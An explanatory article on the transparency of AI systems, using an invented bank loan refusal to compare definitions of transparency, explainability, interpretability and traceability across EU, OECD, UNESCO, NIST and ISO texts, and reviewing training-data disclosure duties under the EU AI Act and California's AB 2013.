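# Transparency of AI systems and the ability to contest their decisions

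## What it means for an AI system to be transparent

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is transparent when the people concerned can know the relevant facts about what data it relies on, how it works, and how people build and use it. A system that lacks transparency is opaque. The principle of transparency matters most where organisations use AI to make or support decisions about people, as in lending, hiring and welfare.

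Ethical guidelines for AI include transparency more often than any other principle. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft technical standard for transparency, cites a count in which 73 of 84 sets of guidelines included it. The paper also notes that each set defines the term vaguely and in its own way, so the guidelines agree mostly on the word, not on its meaning. It argues that transparency matters because AI systems do go wrong and someone has to find out how and why, because users need to understand the systems they work with, and because nobody can hold an organisation to account without such knowledge.

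### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores every loan applicant with this formula:

score = 40 + income − 2 × debt + 3 × years at present address

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Maya, an invented applicant, has an income of 32, a recorded debt of 9 and one year at her address. Her score is 40 + 32 − 18 + 3 = 57, so the bank refuses her.

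The formula is a model, a rule that turns facts about a case into an output, here a score. Income, debt and years at the address are its features, the facts that go in. The starting 40 and the multipliers 1, −2 and 3 are its parameters. A person does not have to choose these numbers. In machine learning, a developer gathers training data, here records of past loans that show each borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid. A computer procedure then searches for the parameters whose scores best separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. If borrowers who had lived longer at their address repaid more often in those records, the model will add points for years at an address, even if nobody at the bank believes that moving house makes a person unreliable.

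The bank itself chose the threshold of 60, which turns the score into a decision. A bank willing to accept more defaults could have set it at 55 and lent to Maya.

Suppose also that a software company developed the model and sold it to the bank. The company is the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system to make or support decisions. Real credit models usually have many more features and are often impossible to work by hand. Maya's example is deliberately simple so that, if she cannot find out why the bank refused her, the difficulty of the mathematics is not the reason.

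### Three statements of the principle

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in 2019. The group listed what should be open to view: "the data, the system and the business models" (quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency*, guidance from an EU-funded project). For Maya, the data are the figures on her file and the loan records behind the model, the system is the formula, and the business model covers the bank's reasons for using a score at all. Winfield and colleagues summarise the guidelines as dividing transparency into traceability (records that let someone follow a result back to its origins), explainability (an account of why the system produced an output) and communication.

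Under *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, those who develop and operate AI should provide meaningful information for four purposes. The first is to give people a general understanding of AI systems and their limits, and the second is to make them aware when they are dealing with one. The third is to help those affected understand an output by giving them plain information, where "feasible and useful", on the data, factors and logic behind it. The fourth is to enable those harmed by an output to challenge it. The feasibility qualifier applies only to the third purpose, but in its commentary the OECD also softens the fourth, asking for the factors and logic only as far as practicable.

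UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, comes closer to setting out a procedure. It says that people should know when AI informs a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a named member of staff with the power to review and correct the decision. UNESCO argues that without transparency, people may be unable to challenge decisions effectively, and so may not get a fair trial or an effective remedy.

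All three bodies look beyond the model to how an organisation uses it. They disagree most clearly about code. The OECD says transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. UNESCO accepts that serious threats to human rights may require an organisation to share both. The two positions are easier to reconcile when one considers who would receive the code, since an inspector could make far more use of it than Maya could.

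### When a fact is knowable

An organisation can publish a great deal without informing people, so a definition of transparency needs to test what they can actually know. A fact is knowable to a person if that person can obtain it, understand it and check it with reasonable effort. The nearest precedent is in science policy, where the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) set out a standard of "intelligent openness" for research data. Data must be accessible and easy to locate, intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them, usable, and assessable, so that others can judge their reliability and the competence of those who produced them.

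Disclosing information may not be enough to make an AI system transparent. Suppose Maya asks the bank where it got its figure for her debt, and it sends her a link to an archive of forty thousand files, one of which holds the answer. She still doesn't have the answer in any useful sense. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on the work of communication scholar Cynthia Stohl to describe this kind of opacity, which an organisation can create by accident or on purpose when it releases so much information that nobody can find what they need.

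If the bank sends her the model itself as a table of parameters for variables labelled only X1, X2 and X3, she has every parameter but cannot tell which one applies to her debt. The Royal Society's remedy is metadata, notes that explain what the data are.

A disclosure can also be clear but impossible for Maya to check. A letter that reads "your score was too low, mainly because of your existing debt" takes no expertise to follow, but she cannot tell whether it is true. With the formula and her three figures, she could redo the sum and reach 57, but that would show only that the published formula gives 57, not that the bank used it on the day. Confirming that the bank used it takes access to the bank's records, which an inspector may have and Maya will not. People therefore often have to rely on someone else to check. The Royal Society acknowledges a similar limit in science, where most citizens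 cannot master the evidence themselves and have to rely on what they can judge of scientific practice and standards.

Publishing information about an AI system may not be enough to make its users aware of it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about the transparency of such tools. Only 29% of users knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's testing and limits, compared with 73% of builders. Anyone can open a published system card, so secrecy is a poor explanation for this difference. Users who knew of the cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 for builders. Among users, 28% thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. These are self-reports about chatbots and similar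 tools from people who chose to use them, so they do not measure what someone refused a loan can find out.

As Murray-Rust and colleagues recount, David Heald calls transparency nominal when an organisation provides information that its audience cannot understand or use, and effective when the audience can. Murray-Rust and colleagues count transparency as meaningful only if it also supports the possibility of action. There is a case for leaving out of the definition both action and the Royal Society's fourth requirement, that data be usable. People often claim that contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, depends on transparency. If "transparent" already meant "useful for a challenge", that claim would be true by definition and could not be tested against evidence.

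All of this assumes that there is a fact to know. If the bank never recorded where the figure of 9 came from, it cannot tell Maya now, however open it is. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) build their account on this point in *Transparency as Answerability*. They hold that a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that its structure can settle that role's legitimate questions, which are those that follow from the role's rights, duties and practical responsibilities. They deliberately leave aside whether the person would understand the answer. Their condition comes before the three tests of knowability and cannot replace them. Because an organisation cannot disclose what it did not record, it has to design for transparency before the first decision.

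### What there is to know, and who needs to know it

The facts worth knowing about an AI system fall under data, system and process. Data covers the training data and the figures about the person. System covers the model, its threshold and its performance. Process covers how people built, tested and bought the system, how they use it, and who answers for it. Process is wider than the EU expert group's "business models" and includes much of what a person needs to know after a refusal. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching page from the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists six types of explanation, and only two mainly concern data or the model's reasoning. The other four concern responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and impact, and depend heavily on what people did while designing and running the system.

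Audiences need different parts of this. In Maya's case the needs look roughly as follows.

| Audience | Data | System | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | What kinds of records the bank scores people on | That a model scores applicants, and how often it errs for different groups | Why the bank uses it and who is responsible |
| The user (a loan officer) | Where the figures come from and how old they may be | What a score of 57 means and how reliable scores near 60 are | When the officer may depart from the score |
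| The affected person (Maya) | Her own three figures and their sources | How those figures led to 57, and that the threshold was 60 | Whether a person looked at her case, and whom to ask for a review |
| An auditor or regulator | The training data, their origin and their gaps | The full model, with the means to run it on test cases | Logs, model versions, test reports and the contract between provider and bank |

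The division into audiences is partly a matter of convention. The P7001 draft that Winfield and colleagues describe has five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a separate scale from 0 to 5, so a system can score well for investigators and badly for users. At the lowest level, a certifier sees documents that show how the maker tested the system; higher levels may require source code and details of the training data. The draft covers loan recommendation systems, but its main example of a user is someone living with a care robot, who both operates the machine and bears the consequences. In lending, the loan officer uses the model while Maya bears the consequences, and an explanation written for the officer may never reach her.

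Responsibility for answering is also split. The provider knows how it trained the model, and the bank knows where it got Maya's debt figure and why it set the threshold at 60. Brännström and colleagues found the same division when they assessed a recruitment tool that a Swedish municipality was preparing to adopt. A candidate's question, "why was I rejected?", concerns the whole hiring process and not just the algorithm, so an answer may need information from both the provider and the municipality. An assessment of the provider's product alone can miss the information the municipality holds.

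### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) traces the opacity of machine learning to secrecy, lack of expertise and the complexity of the models. Each of these causes blocks knowledge at a different point and needs a different remedy.

A system can be opaque because information about it is kept secret. The bank's formula is short enough to disclose easily, so if Maya cannot see it, the bank or the provider has chosen to withhold it. Disclosure fixes this kind of opacity. A system can also be opaque because people lack the expertise to understand the information they are given. If Maya receives program code instead of a formula, a plain-language explanation or a competent adviser can help her.

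Complex models can be hard for experts to understand too. Burrell gives the example of a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, one on top of the other. The network does not divide the task into parts of that kind, and its parameters do not correspond to any such description. If the bank replaced its formula with a network of a million parameters and published them all, its own engineers might still struggle to explain why Maya scored 57.

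Researchers disagree about how much of the opacity of AI systems comes from complexity and how much from secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that the debate has focused too much on models that are impossible to understand and too little on deliberate concealment. Decision-makers usually defend concealment by saying that competitors would otherwise copy the system or applicants would game it. The paper accepts that both can happen, but it defines gaming narrowly, as behaviour that gets someone a result they don't deserve. By this definition, an applicant who registers at a parent's old address to collect points for years of residence is gaming the formula. An applicant who pays off a debt because the bank told her that debt counts is not gaming it, since she has become a better borrower and the disclosure hasn't harmed the bank.

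On complexity, they point out that the decision-maker controls how opaque the model is by choosing it, that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that an organisation can disclose its objectives and training data even when nobody can follow the calculation. This argument is persuasive for a lender that uses a handful of numerical features. It is weaker for a bank that uses a large language model to read applicants' letters, because no short formula does that job nearly as well. But the bank can still tell applicants that it chose to judge them by their letters.

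## How transparency differs from explainability, interpretability and traceability

Writers on AI often use transparency, explainability, interpretability and traceability interchangeably, but a bank can have some of these without the others, so each needs its own definition. A system is explainable if someone can tell its audience, in terms they can follow, why it produced an output. Maya, for example, might be told that her debt lowered her score by 18 points, leaving it three short of the threshold.

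Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's workings, either directly or by studying its internals. The bank's formula is highly interpretable because a reader can take in all of it at once. Traceability means that records let someone follow a result back through the data, the model version and the human steps behind it. For Maya's 57, those records would show where her debt figure came from, which version of the formula the bank ran and who set the threshold.

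A system is explainable if its decisions can be explained, whether or not anyone explains them. If the bank could explain its refusal but chooses not to, its system is still explainable even though the decision goes unexplained.

### Where the official definitions conflict

PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* reproduces the EU expert group's definition of transparency, which has three parts. Traceability means documenting datasets, processes and decisions. Explainability covers the technical process and the human decisions around it, including why an organisation deployed the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

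The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead treats three notions as "distinct characteristics that support each other" in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that it is now revising. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a third scheme. Their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) uses explainability as an umbrella term for most of what others call interpretability, and leaves transparency outside it.

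| | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | The whole, made up of traceability, explainability and communication | People can explain the technical process and the related human decisions | Not one of the three parts |
| NIST | Information about the system and its outputs is available ("what happened") | A representation of the system's mechanisms ("how") | The meaning of an output, given the system's purpose ("why") |
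| ISO/IEC | Appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | No general distinction from explainability; a model is "intrinsically" interpretable if its structure makes its decision process intelligible |

A bank that promises transparency in the EU group's sense owes Maya an explanation, but under NIST's definition it might only have to tell her that a model scored her at 57 and that the threshold was 60.

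Sources also disagree about which term covers the "why" of a decision. NIST assigns it to interpretability, while the US technology trade group ITI (2022), following an ISO standard, assigns it to explainability. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, also treats it as a matter for explanation. NIST has also changed how it defines these terms. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) described transparency as whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability as whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision.

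ISO and IEC have also changed what an organisation must do to be transparent. Their 2022 vocabulary required only that it make appropriate information available. TS 6254 changed "made available" to "communicated", and the newer transparency taxonomy, standard 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes stakeholders as receiving the information. A bank could meet the 2022 wording by posting a document on its website, but the later wordings seem to require that the document reach people. None of the three expressly requires that people understand the information. AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records a proposal to define transparency in terms of "faithful" and "understandable" information, but neither word appears in the published definitions.

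The taxonomy also includes kinds of transparency that go beyond explanation. It has separate levels for the dataset, the model, the system and its wider context, which includes labour practices and environmental effects. The bank would become more transparent if it published its model's energy use, but its decision to refuse Maya would be no easier to explain.

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the EU guidelines, the EU's AI Act and the 2022 ISO vocabulary. At least two of the researchers checked each document against a list of criteria, such as whether it called for explanations of particular outputs. The paper concluded that no two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. Only the ISO vocabulary did not explicitly mention people who, like Maya, are affected by a system they don't use. This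 was a pilot study and the ratings involved judgement, but it covered some of the most influential documents in Europe.

### What it takes to understand a model

The official definitions do not specify what it means to understand a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three ways to understand how a model works, which it calls "transparency" but which count as interpretability in the sense used here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it, for instance well enough to prove that training will arrive at a unique solution.

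Even Maya's formula can be simulatable without being decomposable or algorithmically transparent. The version with variables labelled only X1, X2 and X3 is not decomposable, but it is still simulatable because anyone given the three inputs can do the sum. If the provider found the formula by a random search that nobody can analyse, readers could still do the sum, but they would not know whether a second search would produce the same formula. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an overview of the field, states that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That can be true only if simulatability includes the other two properties, and Lipton does not define it that way.

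The terms have also changed meaning. For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. If the bank trains its formula by a well-understood method but keeps the formula secret, the formula is transparent by Lipton's definition but not by the newer one.

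Lipton uses his distinctions to argue that linear models, which add up weighted features as the bank's formula does, are not always more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and one built on heavily processed features may not be decomposable. A parameter can also mislead even when it is readable. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, the three points the bank gives for each year at an address might partly stand in for an applicant's age.

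In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) discusses scientists who depend on computer systems that are not fully transparent to them. Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a skilled user might have. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data.

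Errors can arise at any of these levels. Cosmologists implemented the same model in two standard software packages, using the same intended algorithm, and found coding errors by comparing the results. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the code. For Maya, functional transparency would mean knowing the formula, structural transparency would mean knowing, say, that the software rounds down years at an address, and run transparency would mean knowing which figures and which version the bank used on the day.

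Run transparency has no counterpart among Lipton's three notions. It is closest to traceability, since people can usually learn about a past run only from records. But traceability also covers human steps outside the program, such as a loan officer's decision to follow the score.

Creel argues that any of the three forms can exist without the others. With a small neural network, for example, an observer can trace every artificial neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly. Creel also objects to simulatability as a test of transparency, because a person can follow one path from an input to an output without understanding the whole model. A program might have only one path that is easy to trace, the one that ends in an error message. Creel acknowledges that Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to follow every path. The appropriate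 standard depends on the reader's purpose. Maya needs to follow only her own case, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know how the model treats everyone.

Lipton and Creel also classify post hoc explanations differently. These explanations are computed after the fact, usually without reading the model's internals. Lipton contrasts them with transparency, whereas Creel holds that at least one post hoc method, which fits a simple model around a single decision, provides a limited form of functional transparency. Creel accepts that the original system does not decide in the way the simple model does.

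### Four test cases

Four variations on the bank's system show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. In the first, the bank uses a neural network with a million parameters and publishes them all. In the second, it keeps its short formula secret. In the third, it uses a provider's model that it cannot open, but logs every input, output, model version and human step. In the fourth, it uses the short formula and tells Maya that it refused her because of her employment history, which the formula does not consider.

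| Case | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public network that nobody can read | Partial: people can obtain the parameters but cannot learn from them why Maya scored 57 | Uncertain: depends on whether post hoc methods give a true account | Fails | Unknown: the parameters do not show which data the bank used |
| Secret formula | Fails for Maya, may hold for an inspector | Holds: the bank could explain the score | Holds for anyone allowed to see it | Unknown: depends on the bank's records |
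| Sealed model with complete logs | Partial: people with access to the logs can know the steps but not the workings | Uncertain: the logs alone do not give the model's reasons | Fails for everyone outside the provider | Holds |
| Fluent but false explanation | Fails for Maya on the reason for her refusal | Holds, since a true account is possible, but the letter does not give it | Holds for anyone allowed to see the formula | Unknown: any records might expose the falsehood |

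People call both the published network and the secret formula black boxes, but ISO/IEC TS 6254 has separate terms for the two problems. It calls a system a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if its structure does not make its decision process intelligible. The published network is open but opaque. The secret formula is closed to Maya, but she could read it easily if the bank let her see it. *Seeing without knowing* criticises a tendency to equate seeing a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

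Transparency also depends on who has the information. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency*, a teaching page based on work by Ostmann and Dorobantu, distinguishes internal transparency, towards people inside the organisation, from external transparency, towards customers, regulators and the public. The bank's analysts may know everything about the secret formula while applicants know nothing about it.

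The EU expert group anticipated situations like that of the sealed model. According to a summary of its guidelines, *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), where explanation is unavailable, an organisation may need other measures, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. Logs are a reasonable substitute for some purposes. For example, they could show that the bank entered the wrong debt figure, but an auditor would also need enough cases to compare, or permission to run tests, to show that the model gave debt too much weight.

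It is debatable whether the bank has explained anything in the fourth case. In TS 6254, an explanation can express either a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to support the decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose Maya had recently changed jobs and the bank also had a rule against lending to anyone who had done so, but nobody applied it. The letter would then give a valid justification for a refusal that the bank made on other grounds. Under the specification, an explanation for end users may also put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

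This definition is too permissive for a person who wants to know why a decision went against her. The workshop at the AI Standards Hub proposed a stricter one, under which an explainable system can "correctly" produce the reasons for its own behaviour. Lipton gives a reason to prefer it when he warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible ones that mislead. He compares this to hiring and university admissions, where people have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. An account of why a system produced an output should therefore count as an explanation only if it is true.

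### Whether one property implies another

Interpretability comes closest to implying explainability. Someone who understands the formula can explain in general why applicants get the scores they do, but to explain Maya's 57 they also need her figures. If the bank deleted those figures, nobody could recover them from the formula and the score, because an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and one year at their address would also score 57. Explaining a particular decision therefore takes some traceability as well as an understanding of the model. It also takes someone who can put the reasons in terms the audience can follow.

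A system can be explainable without being interpretable. Lipton notes that people explain their decisions even though nobody can follow how their brains work. Similarly, an accurate post hoc explanation of a neural network would not make the network itself interpretable.

As the secret formula shows, a system can be both interpretable and explainable without being transparent to the person it affects. Traceability doesn't guarantee transparency either, because the bank can keep complete logs without showing them to anyone. Nor does traceability guarantee explainability, so the EU group is right to claim only that it "facilitates" explainability.

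Whether transparency implies the other properties depends on its definition. If it only requires an organisation to make information available or communicate it, publishing a network that no one can interpret could count as transparency about the model without providing any explanation. A stricter definition requires that the people concerned be able to know the relevant facts. The reason for the refusal is clearly relevant to Maya, so under this definition the bank is not fully transparent to her unless it can explain the decision and she can get the explanation. Transparency about a past decision also requires records, and therefore some traceability.

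Transparency about reasons doesn't always require an interpretable model. Extensive tests might establish why a network refused Maya, and she could then know the reason even if no one could read the network's parameters. Someone who doubts that such tests can ever be reliable enough will conclude that, for complex models, transparency about reasons does require interpretability. Definitions can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how good the methods are.

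### Who the properties depend on

Interpretability is a property of a model, but it depends on who is reading the model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and calculating the share of correct answers. A different group of people might well have produced a different result for the same formula. Lipton agrees that what counts as a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but he adds that the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree about it. Some people will find the bank's formula harder than others do, but nobody will work through a large neural network by hand.

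It is less clear what transparency is a property of. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that the word can refer either to properties of AI systems or to what human beings are in a position to know. ISO and IEC call it a property of the system, yet they define it by whether information reaches stakeholders, which depends on what an organisation does. PyKale also calls it a property of the system, but holds that a system can be transparent to a data scientist and not to a customer.

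Transparency is a relation between an organisation, its system and the people concerned, so it can change even when the model and the people do not. Suppose the bank publishes its secret formula. The system becomes more transparent to Maya. But neither the model nor her skill at arithmetic has changed, so the formula is as interpretable to her as it would have been if she had seen it earlier. If the bank then deletes its records of her application, the system becomes less transparent to her again.

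One objection is that a relation of this kind is hard to certify, since an assessor cannot examine a product and declare it transparent once and for all. The P7001 draft partly answers this objection with separate scales for different audiences, so an assessor can rate what a system offers each group. But a provider cannot guarantee transparency by building an interpretable model, because transparency also depends on what the bank records and what it tells its applicants.

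## What can be known about the data

The bank relied on two kinds of data when it refused Maya. It scored her with a formula that the software company had derived from training data, the records of past loans, and it used three figures it had on file about her. A fault in the training data can distort every applicant's score, and an auditor is better placed than Maya to find it. Maya may be the only person who can recognise a fault in her own file, which affects only her.

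### What a datasheet records

A datasheet is a document that accompanies and describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing it from the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with their components. In a datasheet, the people who assembled the data explain why they did so, what the data contain, how they collected, cleaned and labelled them, and which uses they consider suitable.

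A datasheet for the bank's loan records would give the years and regions the loans came from and explain the labels, for instance whether a borrower counted as having defaulted after one missed payment or after three. It should also describe what data is missing. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records hold no outcomes for the applicants it turned away. A model trained on those records will score such people without having learned from any of them, and reading the formula would not reveal this.

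The reliability of a datasheet depends on what its writers remember and how candid they are. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that developers create datasets through improvised and repeated choices, then document them as if they had followed a tidy sequence of steps. The company's datasheet might record that the company left out loans below 1,000 euros, but not that an analyst tried several cut-offs and kept the one that gave the best results.

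### Tracing where data came from

The provenance of a dataset is the history of who created it, from what sources and on what terms. Developers often build new datasets by merging old ones, and each time they can lose track of a source or of the licence that sets out what others may do with the data. To trace provenance, an auditor has to split a collection into its parts, find where each part first appeared, and compare its creators' terms with those now displayed beside it.

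*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, which is further training that can, for example, teach a language model to follow instructions. Legal and AI experts guided the audit, and people recorded each dataset's identity, characteristics and origins with some help from software. The auditors found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing in more than 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%.

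The experts chose these datasets because developers use them widely, so obscurity can't explain the poor records. The figures show that a developer who trusts the label on a hosting site may unintentionally misdescribe its own data. They don't show how accurate the records are for the web pages that language models also learn from, or for a bank's private loan files.

### What the EU asks developers to publish

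Maya's formula came from loan records, but a bank that used a large language model to read applicants' letters would depend on data that neither the bank nor its applicants had seen. The EU's AI Act requires providers of such general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

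On the form, providers give the size of the training data only in broad bands. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. How much they must disclose about a source depends on its type. The table lists the requirements for each type beside the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company dated one day before it put the model on the EU market.

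| Source | What the form asks for | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the others. "Large" means over 3% of the public datasets used for that medium, such as text or images | Common Crawl, with no link or version, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are licences, and for which media | "Other", an option missing from the official form, with a note about "broad partnerships" |
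| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a description of the content | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Pages collected by crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026, and types of site, but no domain names |
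| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data (made by other AI models) | The names of those models if they are on the market, and some information about any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

Someone who runs a small news site can search her server's logs for visits from GPTBot and opt out of future crawling, but she can't find out whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on her articles. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, released in dated versions. If OpenAI had named the versions it used, she could have looked for her site in them. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the start date for crawling is more than two years before its own founding.

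Even a complete answer might not have helped her. If a developer had taken pages from 20 million domains, it would have to name 2 million of them, and a small site could easily be left off the list. The European Commission recommends that developers tell the owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether their content was used, but this is voluntary. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a think tank that had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, criticises the form's broad size bands. Maynard, who compiled the published summaries into a dataset to compare them, similarly finds that the form limits what any single summary can reveal.

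### How developers have filled in the form

The obligation to publish a summary of training content took effect in August 2025 for new models. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not enforce the obligation until 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the summary form but did not carry its title.

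They graded these five documents against 242 criteria. For each criterion, an evaluator gave 1, 0.5 or 0 points and weighted the result by importance. The transparency criteria measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness criteria measured whether the intended readers could obtain and understand it. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. In answer to a question about the use of public data, Microsoft had written that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

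These grades involve judgement. One researcher scored each document and then reviewed the scores with a second researcher, so the grades don't reflect two independent opinions. A high grade doesn't always mean that a reader learns much. Bria AI scored well with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. Readers also can't tell from a summary alone whether the developer left out a source.

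By the time enforcement began, the large developers had started to publish summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab gave most summaries about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Researchers found some of them only by following several links or by chance. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Some wrote that they "may" take a certain measure against illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether they did.

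By early December 2026, the number of summaries listed in *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the AI Accountability Lab, had risen to 80. Another 46 models appeared to need a summary but lacked one, though that count is preliminary, partly because one summary can sometimes cover several related models. The best grades still went mostly to small, open projects such as Pleias and Apertus. GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the graded models from Anthropic, Google and Meta did about as well. The prospect of enforcement probably persuaded large developers to fill in the form but not to do it well.

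The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary of their training data, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work, so the owner of a news site would still have to establish for herself whether her articles were used.

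### California's looser law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*, the law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also cover companies that materially modify someone else's model. A bank that adapted a language model and offered it to the public might therefore have to check whether the law applies.

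The summary has to address twelve topics, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. But Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the legislature did not define "high-level", and Mondaq notes that the law includes no specific penalty. An assessor can see when a developer has left out the domain names requested on the EU form, but it is harder to tell when an answer under the California law is too vague.

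OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published statements by the January deadline. OpenAI's statement lists broad categories such as publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets and user data. Orr observes that copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Orr also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers, which in December 2025 still ranked the composition of training data among the most opaque aspects of AI.

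xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing the law. It argues that the law compels speech and forces the company to give up trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March to block enforcement while the case continues. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that ruling on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

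### Why developers disclose so little

One reason developers leave out domain names is fear of copyright suits. Naming a website gives the site's owner evidence for a claim, and even a developer that expects to win may prefer to avoid the expense. However, the Commission designed the summary partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so leaving out the names withholds them from people the rule is supposed to inform.

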